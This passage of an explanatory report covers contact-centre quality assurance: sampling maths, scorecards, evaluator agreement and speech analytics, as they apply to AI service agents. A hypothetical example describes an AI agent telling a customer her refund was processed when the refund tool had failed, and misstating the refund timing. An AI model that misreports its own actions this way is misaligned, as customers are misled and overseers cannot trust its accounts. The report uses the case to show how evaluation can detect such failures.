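The failure rate was 18% in the first group and 34% in the second. TIGTA multiplied each rate by the number of calls in its group and estimated that about 1 million of the 3.8 million calls, or 28%, had fallen short. This is slightly above the 26% in the sample because the second group, which had the higher failure rate, was larger.

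The margins were wider than planned. TIGTA's 95% intervals run from about 107,000 to 522,000 poor calls in the first group and from 507,000 to 1.14 million in the second. Combined, they put the total between roughly 0.7 million and 1.5 million. The extra width is probably partly because TIGTA drew only half of the first group's sample from a phone line that took 95% of the group's calls.

This is good evidence for a legislature that wants to know whether poor service is common, since even the bottom of the range is about one call in five. It is much weaker evidence for comparing individual phone lines. Evaluators found faults in 16 of 33 calls to the taxpayer advocate line and 6 of 33 calls to the identity theft line, with margins of error of about 17 and 13 percentage points.

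The IRS had already found similar problems in its own random samples. TIGTA read the agency's quality reports from October 2020 to July 2025 and found the same faults recurring, including failed transfers and incomplete research. The training that followed the sampling had not removed them.

### The chance of seeing a rare breach

Suppose a share p of conversations contains a breach, and evaluators review n conversations at random. Each review has a chance of 1 − p of turning up a sound conversation, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one breach is therefore

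1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a breach occurs in one conversation in a thousand, reviewers have an 18% chance of seeing it in a sample of 200 conversations, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a 95% chance in 3,000.

A centre that finds no breach in n random reviews can reverse the calculation to work out how common the breach could still be. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the breach rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. When n is large, p is very close to 3/n, so the centre can use what statisticians call the rule of three and be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

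By this rule, TIGTA's 200 recordings were too few to show much about rare misconduct. If none of them had contained a disclosure of someone else's tax record, the true rate could still have been as high as 1.5%, or about 56,000 calls in three months.

Both formulas also assume that evaluators recognise every breach they review. If they notice only half, the effective rate halves and the upper limit for a clean sample doubles to 6/n. Reading more transcripts will not reveal faults that leave no sign in them.

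### Two hundred representatives or one AI agent

If a contact centre with 200 representatives handles 200,000 calls a month and reviews 4,000 of them, each representative takes about 1,000 calls and has about 20 reviewed. A representative who breaks a rule on 5% of calls affects about 50 customers a month, but the chance that all 20 reviewed calls are sound is 0.95^20, or 36%. A month with no breaches found is weak evidence of good conduct, since 20 sound calls are compatible with a breach rate of up to 14%.

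Now suppose one AI agent takes all the calls. All 4,000 reviews are then reviews of the same system, which gives the results below.

| What is being checked | Reviews | Chance of seeing a breach | Highest plausible rate if none is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative who breaches on 5% of calls | 20 | 64% | 14% |
| An AI agent that breaches on 0.1% of calls | 4,000 | 98% | 0.075% |
| An AI agent that breaches on 0.01% of calls | 4,000 | 33% | 0.075% |
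| An AI agent that breaches on 0.1% of calls and changes weekly | 1,000 per version | 63% | 0.3% |

At a breach rate of 0.1%, the AI agent harms 200 customers a month, and the sample almost always includes at least one of them. At 0.01% it harms 20, and the sample misses all of them 67% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20, evaluators would need to review about 30,000 calls, or 15% of the total, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per call.

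The AI agent's breaches are no easier to find than the same number of breaches by people. If the agent harmed 50 customers a month, as the bad representative did, 4,000 reviews would miss them all 37% of the time, almost exactly the representative's figure. But if reviewers found no breaches in 4,000 of the agent's calls, that would put a low upper limit on its breach rate. The same result spread over 200 people would put that limit on the centre's overall rate but leave each person's rate uncertain.

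Human representatives share some errors too. McNair and Webber find that policies, processes and tools cause most of the unresolved issues at COPC's clients. When every representative follows the same bad instruction, the centre can pool their calls as it would an AI agent's.

### What reduces the advantage

The 4,000 reviews count as a single sample only if the AI agent stays the same all month. If the company updates it every week, each version gets 1,000 reviews. Even if reviewers find no errors in a week, an error rate of up to 0.3% remains plausible, which is 150 calls at a volume of 50,000 a week. Combining the four weeks gives the average for the month, which can hide one bad version among three good ones.

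Large changes in common behaviour remain easy to see. If goodwill credits rise from 4% to 12% of complaints after an update, reviewing 1,000 complaints from before and 1,000 from after would measure the rise to within about 2 points. But if a serious breach rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same reviews would contain about one case before and two after, which could easily be chance. A centre that knows when an update takes effect can at least review 1,000 calls from the first day, and so reach the 0.3% limit within about a day instead of a week.

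A random sample can also miss errors on rare topics. If 40 of the month's 200,000 callers ask about bereavement fares and the AI agent gives all of them the wrong rule, a random sample of 4,000 calls has a 45% chance of including none of theirs. The errors would also barely affect the centre's average. Applying the rule of three to this topic would be misleading, because a breach rate below 0.075% across all calls is compatible with a rate of 100% among calls about bereavement fares.

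An AI agent's uniformity helps here, provided that someone knows which topic to check. If the agent always gives the same wrong answer, an evaluator needs to read only one of the 40 conversations to find it. Two hundred human representatives might each remember the rule differently, so an evaluator would learn little about the other conversations from reading one. The centre can therefore learn a lot by sorting the AI agent's conversations by topic and reviewing a few from each, including topics that rarely come up. It still has to weight the results before averaging them.

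Faults can also cluster in time. Suppose a lookup tool fails one afternoon, and the AI agent gives 200 callers invented delivery dates. If evaluators draw their 4,000 calls at random from the whole month, they have a 98% chance of including at least one of the 200. If they instead take 1,000 calls from each of four days for convenience, in a month with 20 working days, they have an 80% chance of missing the day of the failure.

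Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of reviews by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reviews from each day and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike calls from the same day are than calls from different days. Even if ρ is only 0.01, 4,000 reviews from four days estimate the centre's average only as precisely as about 364 independent reviews would.

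## Scorecards: what a quality score measures

Evaluators can only count the faults their scorecard covers. If the scorecard has no question about whether refunds went through, the centre will record no failed refunds, however many conversations its evaluators read.

### How answers become a score

Most scorecard questions are answered yes, no or not applicable. Others use a scale, such as 1 to 5 for empathy. Each question is worth a number of points, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available on the questions that applied. Suppose a form has four questions worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. If the 20-point question does not apply and the representative misses only the 30-point one, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

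A rating scale can distinguish a curt reply from a rude one, but it also gives evaluators more room to disagree. COPC recommends yes-or-no scoring, with each question covering one point. It also advises centres to record why something went wrong separately from whether it did. For example, the main question might be whether the representative resolved the issue. If not, the evaluator picks a reason from a list, such as a failure to ask the right questions, a system fault or a company policy.

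Deducting points works badly for serious faults. If disclosing a customer's medical details loses 10 points out of 100, a representative can do it and still score 90%. Classing such a fault as a critical error solves this by failing the whole conversation, but a form can have too many critical errors.

In the early 2000s the IRS treated every quality question in its telephone review as a "fatal flaw", so a single mistake made the whole call "inaccurate". *How the Quality of Responses the IRS Provides to Taxpayer Inquiries Is Measured* (Cecco and Hoopengardner, 2002) gives the example of a representative who helps a taxpayer for 45 minutes and makes a minor mistake at the end. That call failed just like one in which the taxpayer got the wrong answer. With this kind of scoring, calls are also more likely to fail when the form is longer. If representatives get each of 20 items right 98% of the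 time, and their errors are independent, only 67% of calls will pass. The IRS therefore planned to sort the questions under five headings, much like those it uses today, and to treat only questions about the effect on the customer as fatal flaws.

COPC sorts critical errors into three classes. Customer-critical errors, such as leaving an issue unresolved, affect the customer. Business-critical errors cost the company money or leave out essential documentation. Compliance-critical errors break a law or regulation or expose the company to liability. COPC's *Compliance Critical Error* lists false information about prices or policies as an example, so an AI agent that invented a refund rule would fall into this class.

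COPC advises centres to report each class of error separately, because a single score can obscure a poor result in one class. In an example from COPC's *Improve Your Customer Experience*, a centre scored 86% overall, but only 60% of its conversations were free of customer-critical errors. 70% were free of business-critical errors, and all were free of compliance-critical errors. These three figures average 77%, so the 86% presumably came from averaging individual questions, most of which representatives get right even in conversations with a critical error. In COPC's 2022 survey, 74% of executives said their centres measured all three classes.

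### Six common questions

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list 30 questions from the scorecards of real contact centres, 20 subjective and 10 objective. The list consists of six distinct questions, each worded five ways. The four subjective ones are whether the customer had a positive experience, whether the representative avoided helping, whether the representative listened actively, and whether the representative matched the customer's tone. The two objective ones are whether the representative resolved the issue, and whether the representative gave out personal details, such as a date of birth, before the caller had supplied them.

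The guidance for evaluators is lenient. A customer's experience counts as positive if they show no dissatisfaction at the end of the call, even if the representative didn't solve the problem. An issue counts as resolved if the representative offers a solution or a full explanation and the customer acknowledges it with a word such as "okay". Evaluators can therefore mark a refund issue as resolved based on the conversation alone, without checking whether the refund went through. Similarly, the question about personal details depends on who mentioned the date of birth first, so a representative who accepted a stolen one from an impostor would pass.

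### Polite calls with wrong answers

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the call centres of 10 of the largest companies offering drug plans under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It asked five ordinary questions to which it already knew the answers. GAO found 98% of the representatives easy to understand, polite and professional, but only about a third of the 864 calls produced an accurate and complete answer. According to ThinkAdvisor's *GAO Pans Drug Plan Call Centers* (2006), GAO drew the questions from Medicare's own list of frequently asked questions and from conversations with officials and consumer advocates. The agency that runs Medicare disputed how GAO evaluated the service.

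Two GAO reports from 2004 also found many wrong answers. Medicare's public help line gave accurate answers to 61% of GAO's 420 calls and inaccurate ones to 29%. On separate lines for doctors and other providers, GAO asked four policy questions 75 times each, and only 4% of the responses were correct and complete.

Contractors for Medicare's help line were already monitoring calls for accuracy and retraining staff with low scores. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that Medicare also check how accurately the staff as a group answered the most common questions. This topic-by-topic review also suits an AI agent.

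GAO's results show that courtesy is poor evidence of accuracy. They are not a direct test of QA scores, because GAO judged the calls itself and its percentages cover only the questions it chose, not all calls. The IRS had stopped using similar test calls partly because, as Cecco and Hoopengardner explain, reviewers were grading answers to fictitious questions and the planted calls were not a sample of real ones.

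COPC offers more direct evidence on QA scores, though it sells advice on redesigning QA programmes. It describes centres with quality scores in the 90s but customer satisfaction or resolution rates in the 60s or 70s. COPC's *Benchmark Review for Quality* describes a luxury car maker's contact centre that reported high scores while customers complained. After a redesign, the centre identified unresolved issues as its biggest problem and raised its resolution rate by more than 20 points in 90 days. This is a client success story with no comparison group, so it shows that a high score can coexist with poor service, but not how often this happens.

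COPC says many forms reward the representative's behaviour instead of the result. It advises centres to fail any conversation that leaves the issue unresolved, even if the representative did everything correctly, but not to count that failure against the representative. In one of its examples, the centre resolved only 57% of issues, and 78% of the failures were unrelated to the representative. The most common cause was a company policy. With an AI agent there is no employee to treat fairly, so the company can score the result and use the trace to look for the cause.

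Scorecards can also give courtesy too much weight. According to COPC's *High Performance Management Techniques Student Manual* (2024), rudeness makes customers dissatisfied, but politeness beyond what they expect does not make them more satisfied. A scorecard that awards points for degrees of warmth therefore measures something customers may not value.

A centre's own resolution figures can also be too high. In COPC's 2022 survey, customers said companies resolved 46% of phone issues at the first contact, while the companies tended to report higher rates. COPC attributes such gaps partly to how companies measure resolution. Some, for example, count an issue as resolved if the customer does not call back within 24 hours.

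### When the score becomes a target

In 2023, 71% of service leaders told Gartner that their quality score was an important metric. Gartner concluded that pursuing high scores leads QA teams to overemphasise behaviour and procedure. It did not measure how far this raises scores above real quality.

The IRS's history suggests how scores can become inflated. Its sites once reviewed their own calls. Cecco and Hoopengardner report that people suspected the sites of bias, which made scores hard to compare between them. Reviewers also once sat beside representatives, who knew which calls counted and could behave differently. The IRS's central reviews and its ban on judging employees by the national scores remove some of these pressures.

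Scores can also be wrong without anyone trying to raise them. In *Improved Internal Controls and Contact Recording Are Needed* (2006), the IRS's inspector general checked 310 completed scorecards from the agency's walk-in offices. It estimated that 21% of the offices' 11,839 scorecards contained errors affecting the score for accuracy to the customer, and 99% contained errors affecting other scores. The scoring system was new, and the inspector general called for the offices to record conversations. The IRS's telephone scores did much better in an audit the same year.

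A company can raise an AI agent's quality score faster than it could raise its staff's, because engineers can rewrite the agent's instructions, score a batch of conversations and repeat until the score improves. If the scorecard rewards apologies and confirmations, the agent may offer more of both without issuing more refunds.

### A refund with full marks

Suppose a customer named Dana tells a shop's AI agent that her $90 blender arrived cracked. The agent apologises, asks for the order number and restates the problem. It then writes that it has refunded the $90 and that it will reach her card within two days. Dana answers, "Okay, thank you," and the agent wishes her a good day.

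In the trace, the agent looked up the order and called the refund tool, which returned an error because refunds above $75 need staff approval. The agent made no further tool calls. Refunds also take five to ten working days under the shop's policy, not two.

The table scores this conversation on Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' six questions and on three new ones.

| Question | From the transcript | With the policy and trace |
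|---|---|---|
| Did the customer have a positive experience? | Pass | Pass |
| Did the agent try to help? | Pass | Debatable |
| Did it listen actively? | Pass | Pass |
| Did it match the customer's tone? | Pass | Pass |
| Did it avoid giving out personal details first? | Pass | Pass |
| Did it resolve the issue? | Pass | Fail |
| Does company policy support what it said? | Cannot tell | Fail |
| Did it do what it said it had done? | Cannot tell | Fail |
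| Did it hand over to a person when it should have? | Cannot tell | Fail |

An evaluator who saw only the transcript would give the agent full marks on the original six questions. If the evaluator also saw the trace and the questions had equal weight, the score would fall only to 83%, or to 67% if the evaluator judged strictly whether the agent had helped. The conversation would fail outright only if the scorecard treated a false claim of resolution as a critical error.

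The same form is safer with human staff, because a representative who announces a refund has probably just entered it.

Any fluent model will usually pass the questions about listening, tone and willingness to help, because the answers depend mostly on wording. These questions can still help reviewers spot an agent that gets stuck in a loop, but they make poor agents look good. Suppose they are worth 80 points out of 100 and every agent earns all 80, while resolving the issue is worth the other 20. An agent that resolves 70% of issues will average 94 points, and one that resolves 40% will average 88.

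A company may train its agent on examples chosen for these qualities. NICE's *26.4 Release Notes* describe a tool that trains AI agents on 20 to 100 of the best human conversations for each type of request. The tool ranks conversations by behaviours such as empathy and active listening, and by other signs of quality, including at least three actions towards a resolution. An agent trained on the top-ranked conversations should score well on empathy and listening, so high marks for those would be weak evidence of how well it does the rest of its work.

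### The questions an AI agent needs

The evaluator needs the version of the company policy in force on the day of the conversation to judge whether it supports what the agent said. Scoring the agent and the policy document separately shows the company which one to correct. For example, if the agent repeats a misprinted price from the document, the agent passes and the document fails.

The evaluator has to check that every action the agent claimed appears in the company's records, which would catch Dana's missing refund. The evaluator also has to check that the customer asked for or agreed to every change in the records, which would catch an unwanted cancellation that the agent never mentioned. Scoring human staff properly takes similar evidence, but in COPC's 2022 survey only 41% of executives said their centres captured representatives' screens.

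A handover question should cover unnecessary transfers as well as missed ones, since an agent that passed every case to a person would never miss a transfer. The evaluator also needs to check that the case reached someone. Contact centres call part of this "escalation accuracy", and 41% of the executives in the same survey said they measured it.

COPC now applies the same standard to people and machines. In February, Campbell (2026) announced the new version in *The COPC CX Standard, Release 8.0*, and COPC's *Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions* say that all certifications will use it from January 2027. According to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*, AI systems must meet the same training and verification requirements as staff, and companies must regularly audit the knowledge their systems draw on. Companies must also take any person or technology that makes frequent errors out of service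 until they have dealt with the problem.

The last rule is stricter for an AI agent than for a representative, because switching off the agent can leave thousands of customers waiting for a person. But the rule covers only frequent errors. An agent that wrongly discloses a customer's records once in every 10,000 conversations may never trigger it, so a company would need a separate rule for rare but serious breaches.

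Vendors also sell scorecards made for AI agents. 3CLogic (2026) released a tool in August that scores every conversation its voice agents handle on measures such as resolution and goal completion. Those are better measures than tone, provided that the tool checks the company's records instead of relying on what the agent said.

### Scorecards written by a model

A company can also ask a language model to write the scorecard. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write scoring criteria. It used 1,147 requests, each with two answers, one of which people had judged better. Annotators who saw only the request wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, and models wrote their own criteria for the same requests. The study then measured how often people and models picked the better answer using each set of criteria. The table gives the results for 100 randomly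 chosen pairs, on which guessing would score about 50%.

| Who applied the criteria | Human-written criteria | Model-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Google's Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The quality of the criteria mattered more than who applied them. Gemini with human-written criteria did far better than people with model-written ones. That result comes from only a hundred pairs, with margins of error of about 5 to 10 points, but it is supported by the larger comparison across seven models, in which human-written criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the models' own.

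The models tended to miss unstated requirements. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. A scorecard with the same flaw could reward an AI agent for calculating a refund promptly when it should first have asked for the date of purchase.

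Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of using a model to generate criteria. The generated criteria covered between 26% and 54% of the human-written ones, and the method with the best coverage started from general criteria that people had written. Generating more sets of criteria for each request brought little or no improvement.

Models also misapplied good criteria. In one case, a judge model recorded that an answer failed an essential requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. On a scorecard, this would mean excusing a critical error because the agent was articulate. A company can prevent this by asking the judge only whether the error occurred and having ordinary software fail any conversation where it did.

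These were general tasks such as chat, coding and science questions, not service calls. The researchers also chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The models wrote their criteria from the request alone, whereas a company can supply its policies, past complaints and known breaches. AI-written scorecards for customer service may therefore be better than the ones tested, at least where the company has written its rules down. The company can test a draft on conversations whose faults it already knows, such as Dana's, and the draft is not ready if that conversation still gets full marks.

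## Calibration: how far human evaluators agree

Two evaluators who saw the full trace of Dana's conversation could still disagree about whether the agent had tried to help. Contact centres try to settle such differences in calibration sessions. In COPC's 2022 survey, 89% of executives said their centres had a calibration process. Most ran it monthly or weekly, and 86% considered it effective.

### How a session works

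Under the procedure in *Call Calibration*, the team receives five or six recordings before a meeting of at least an hour. Everyone scores the calls on the same form. One evaluator then summarises a call, says where they deducted points and gives a total, and the others explain where they differ. A facilitator keeps the discussion on track, records the group's decisions and sends them round afterwards. The group does not have to agree on a final score for that call, as long as its members apply the same criteria to later ones. *Call Calibration* warns against settling a question just because everyone is tired of it.

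Some centres have evaluators listen together and vote on each question instead. Tom Vander Well, a consultant quoted in Call Centre Helper's *How to Calibrate Quality Scores*, considers this probably the least effective method, because the people with the strongest opinions dominate and the others keep quiet. He also advises giving one person the authority to decide disputed points, and keeping a running document of principles for scoring later calls.

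COPC's standard requires centres to check each evaluator's answers at least once a quarter, question by question, against reference answers that the centre accepts as correct. Comparing evaluators with each other shows only that they disagree, but reference answers can show which evaluator is wrong, as long as the reference answers are themselves correct.

Comparing scores on individual questions matters because the usual tolerance for a new team, five points or 10%, applies to the total score. Suppose one evaluator deducts 10 points for a missing greeting and another deducts 10 for a wrong refund rule. Both give the call 90, so their scores are within the tolerance even though they disagree about what went wrong.

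Evaluators may also behave differently when they know a call is for calibration. Vander Well has seen people say what the leader wants to hear during the session, then go back to scoring as they did before. Call Centre Helper therefore recommends comparing everyday scores once each evaluator has reviewed at least 50 calls, and checking for anyone who ticks a box 10 percentage points more or less often than the team. But if evaluators tick a box on half of all calls, the margin of error for 50 calls is about 14 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. Even a real gap does not show who is wrong, and Vander Well notes that the outlier is sometimes more accurate than the rest of the team.

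Calibration makes evaluators more consistent with each other, but they can still all be wrong. If a team decides that "Okay, thank you" proves an issue is resolved, every evaluator will pass Dana's conversation.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of conversations to which two evaluators give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one answer is much more common than the other, because two evaluators who usually say "pass" will often agree by chance.

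Cohen's kappa allows for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each answer, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the evaluators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement and 0.80 as the threshold in many texts. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more evaluators.

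Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement that would result from dealing out the same scores at random. It works with any number of evaluators and with missing scores, and it can take account of how far apart two scores are. In the version for numerical scales, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

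### When breaches are rare

Suppose two evaluators each check the same 1,000 calls for a breach, with these results.

| | Second evaluator flags | Second evaluator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First evaluator passes | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The two evaluators agree on 960 of 1,000 calls, or 96%. Each flags 3% of calls, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.18%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or only 0.31, and alpha is also 0.31. If the second evaluator had passed every call without listening, agreement would have risen to 97% and kappa would have fallen to 0.

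Some researchers blame such low values on the statistic. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether AI coding agents overstep their limits, explains that when violations are rare, p_e is close to 1 and a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly all the conversations were good, which made p_e very high.

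This matters less to a manager who wants only the average breach rate, because both evaluators in the example report 3%. But each evaluator passes two-thirds of the calls that the other flags. If only one person reviews each call, whether a customer's complaint goes any further depends largely on who that person is.

The 3% could also be wrong. If only the 10 calls that both evaluators flagged contain real breaches, the rate is 1%. If instead every flag is right and the evaluators miss breaches independently of each other, each catches a third of the breaches, since each flagged 10 of the 30 that the other found. The total would then be about 90, including 40 that neither noticed.

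Adding a third evaluator and taking the majority answer does not necessarily help. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues labelled their data this way, after three rounds of training and calibrating their annotators. The method works well when evaluators are usually right. But if each evaluator independently catches a third of breaches, a majority will catch only 26% of them, fewer than one evaluator would alone. Following up every call flagged by at least one of the three would catch 70% of breaches but raise more false alarms.

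### How well trained evaluators agree

Few peer-reviewed studies report how far evaluators at commercial contact centres agree. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts the accuracy of manual scoring at 70% to 80%, but this is the consultancy's own estimate from early work on automating QA.

A 2016 study by Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, in *Summarizing Behaviour*, is a rare exception. Eight QA supervisors from one of Europe's largest call centre companies scored real calls with questions based on forms in use, marking each question pass, fail or not applicable. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for some questions on 288 calls to the Paris public transport authority, each scored by three supervisors.

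| Question | Kappa | Calls that the majority failed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the opening procedure | 1.00 | 2 |
| Gave reasons for any wait | 0.90 | 3 |
| Was polite and proactive | 0.65 | 2 |
| Gave clear, complete and concise information | 0.44 | 4 |
| Was able to listen | 0.25 | 12 |
| Listened actively and asked relevant questions | 0.08 | 11 |
| Used positive words | −0.13 | 67 |

The supervisors agreed most on procedure and least on tone and listening. Some questions asked about several things at once, and Danieli and colleagues recommend splitting them.

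Agreement was generally lower on 300 Italian helpdesk calls. Kappa for following the closing script was 0.94 on one batch, but across all 300 calls a majority of supervisors never failed a call on this question. The supervisors had agreed about when the question applied, which is weak evidence that they would agree on a breach.

When two annotators scored 60 of the calls again, they largely repeated their earlier answers. Their consistency was 0.93 after up to 40 days and 0.80 after 41 to 90 days, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators came from lasting differences in personal standards, which calibration could in principle reduce. The second batch of Italian calls, which the supervisors scored under stricter conditions, offers weak evidence for this, since agreement was higher on 8 of the 12 questions but lower on the other 4.

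In *Development and testing of the KERNset*, Smits, Keizer and colleagues (2017) tested a scorecard for nurses in the Netherlands who decide by phone how urgently a patient needs care outside surgery hours. Eight experienced evaluators received four hours of training and practised at home, and three of them scored each of 114 calls. On a five-point scale, two evaluators from outside the nurse's own organisation gave the same score 45% of the time and came within one point 73% of the time. When evaluators rescored a call four weeks later, they repeated their own score only 55% of the time, which leaves limited room for calibration between evaluators to help. Smits and colleagues concluded that more intensive training could improve reliability.

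### The IRS's record of evaluator error

The best public record of evaluators' mistakes comes from the IRS, whose offices once scored their own work. In fiscal year 1993, its Mid-Atlantic Region moved the review of all written work to one district to remove local influence and managers' bias. White reports in *Quality Measures Plan Within the IRS* that measured accuracy dropped substantially at first, as the region had expected.

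The IRS then gave the same written cases to 27 offices across the country. In 645 reviews, the offices' error codes matched a set of reference codes 63% of the time. The test may have exaggerated the disagreement, because the IRS had removed confidential details from the cases and reviewers had to guess at what was missing.

The IRS used a device that let reviewers in one office listen to another office's phone calls. The table shows the share of calls that reviewers judged correct.

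| Office that took the calls | Judged by its own reviewers | Judged from other offices |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 91% (61 of 67) | 66% (38 of 58) |
| Boston | 91% (83 of 91) | 69% (63 of 91) |
| Buffalo | 82% (28 of 34) | 80% (43 of 54) |

Each office had one regular reviewer, with a backup, throughout the test. Brooklyn's reviewer passed 91% of Brooklyn's calls but 69% of Boston's, and Boston's reviewer passed 91% of Boston's calls but 66% of Brooklyn's, so one reviewer being stricter than the other can't explain the gaps. Rivalry between the offices, or leniency towards their own calls, could explain part of them.

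When reviewers from the three offices met in Washington and scored 18 of Buffalo's calls without discussion, all three agreed on whether the answer was right in 15 of them. The sample was small, but it suggests that the reviewers already had similar standards, so more calibration would have done little to correct the bias in the scores they gave their own offices. This bias isn't inevitable, since evaluators in the Dutch study scored their own organisation's calls much as outsiders did, even though they could recognise their colleagues' voices.

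For a later audit, *The Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division's Toll-Free Call Site Accuracy Rate* (2005), the inspector general (TIGTA) rechecked calls to the IRS unit for charities, pension plans and public bodies. Internal reviewers, who had listened live, rated 78.52% of answers accurate. TIGTA's auditors, who used recordings they could replay and pause for research, rated 72.39% accurate.

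The 6-point gap is partly due to the different numbers of calls assessed. The reviewers found 32 wrong answers in 149 calls, and the auditors found 37 in the 134 calls for which they had recordings. If the reviewers' 32 errors were all among those 134 calls, the gap on the same calls would be just under 4 points. The reviewers did much better on simpler questions. They correctly reported every improper disclosure and nearly every case where a representative failed to identify themselves properly.

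The favourable audit of 2006, *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable*, tested only whether reviewers' scores matched their own notes, because the auditors had no recordings. The two matched in 105 of 114 cases, and only two of the other nine involved errors in the accuracy score. This showed that reviewers recorded their judgments faithfully, but the comparison would not reveal that a reviewer had misheard a caller, because the notes would contain the same mistake.

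In TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment* (2019), auditors rechecked calls from early 2018 that the IRS's central reviewers had scored. They found that the reviewers had wrongly scored 8 of 111 calls about tax law (7.2%) and 5 of 116 about tax accounts (4.3%). In all 13 cases, the reviewer had missed an error by the representative.

Those percentages suggest that IRS reviewers missed more errors than they caught. For that filing season the IRS reported 95.3% accuracy on tax law calls, so its reviewers found errors in 4.7%. If they missed errors in another 7.2%, the true error rate was nearly 12% and they caught about 40% of the errors. The same calculation suggests that they caught slightly under half of the errors on account calls. These estimates are rough because TIGTA's samples were small. At 90% confidence, the share of wrongly scored tax law calls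 could be from 3.7% to 12.5%.

The IRS also disputed some of TIGTA's findings. Its reviewers used a flowchart under which they charged an accuracy error only when they definitely knew the mistake would affect the taxpayer. TIGTA wanted the flowchart removed. It argued, for example, that how a refund arrives matters to callers, because a direct deposit generally takes 21 days, a cheque can take nine weeks, and some people borrow money while they wait. Reviewers who all followed the flowchart would agree with each other, so measuring their agreement could not settle whether TIGTA or the IRS was right.

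Margins of error don't cover evaluators' mistakes. The intervals in TIGTA's 2026 audit of 200 calls, for instance, account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the people who listened to the calls.

### Calibration when the conversations come from an AI agent

Companies that use a judge to score an AI agent usually test the judge by comparing its scores with those of human evaluators. How well the evaluators agree with each other then becomes the standard for the judge. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how AI voice agents recover from interruptions, reports that its judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

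How impressive this is depends on how well the people agreed. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 medical research "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and they reached the same verdict on only 28 of the 75. The researchers treat this level of agreement as a realistic ceiling for an automated judge, but a judge could match it and still be wrong about many of the skills. The experts also worked without calibration, so the company could try calibrating its own evaluators to improve their agreement before testing a judge against them.

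A weak human standard can also make an accurate judge look bad. Suppose the 1,000 calls in the earlier example actually contain 90 breaches, and a judge flags exactly those. It would agree with each evaluator on 94% of calls, while the evaluators agree with each other on 96%. Its kappa with each evaluator would be about 0.48, which is higher than the evaluators' kappa with each other but still short of 0.60.

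A company can avoid some of this by calibrating against the trace. Evaluators can check whether a refund appears in the company's records, so the reference need not be a senior colleague's opinion. In a session on Dana's conversation, they could score the transcript first and then open the trace to see what they had missed. Giving evaluators the right documents may also help. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated a student support assistant's answers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.89 on whether the source material supported an answer, but 0.69 on whether the answer was correct. Each figure comes from only about 40 questions.

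Calibrating on random conversations gives evaluators little practice at judging rare breaches. A centre that calibrates on six random conversations a week will discuss 312 in a year. If one conversation in a thousand contains a breach, there is a 73% chance that none of those 312 will. To give evaluators practice, the centre has to include known breaches.

When a centre acts on calibrated scores, a human representative may ignore mistaken coaching, but a mistaken change to an AI agent's instructions affects every later conversation. For example, if evaluators decide that the agent asks too many questions before giving a refund, a new instruction to ask fewer may also stop it from asking for the date of purchase when it needs to. Microsoft recommends re-evaluating AI systems after new releases and configuration changes.

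Human representatives and their managers have a reason to challenge unfair scores, and their appeals expose some of the evaluators' mistakes. An AI agent doesn't appeal, so the company has to assign someone to challenge its scores, preferably before an engineer writes a new instruction for the agent based on a mistaken one.

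## Speech analytics: searching every call

Evaluators can listen to only a few of a centre's calls, however well the centre calibrates them. Speech analytics software can transcribe and search every call, so it can keep up with the number of calls an AI agent handles. But it finds a fault only if the fault leaves recognisable traces in the recording or transcript, and transcripts contain errors.

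### From recording to score

Ideally, the phone system records each speaker on a separate channel, because a word's meaning can depend on who says it. Park (2008), in *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control*, gives the example of "appreciate", which may show that the problem is solved if it comes near the end of a call, but only if the customer says it. With a single mixed recording, the software has to work out who is speaking.

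The software then cuts the recording into pieces, usually at pauses, and a speech recogniser turns each piece into text. Next, the software labels the text, often with phrase rules, which are word patterns written by hand. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (Brunello, Marzano and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for an Italian contact centre that had a rule to detect whether the representative asked the customer's age. The rule matched "how old are you", "you were born in" and several similar phrases. The software can instead use a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled.

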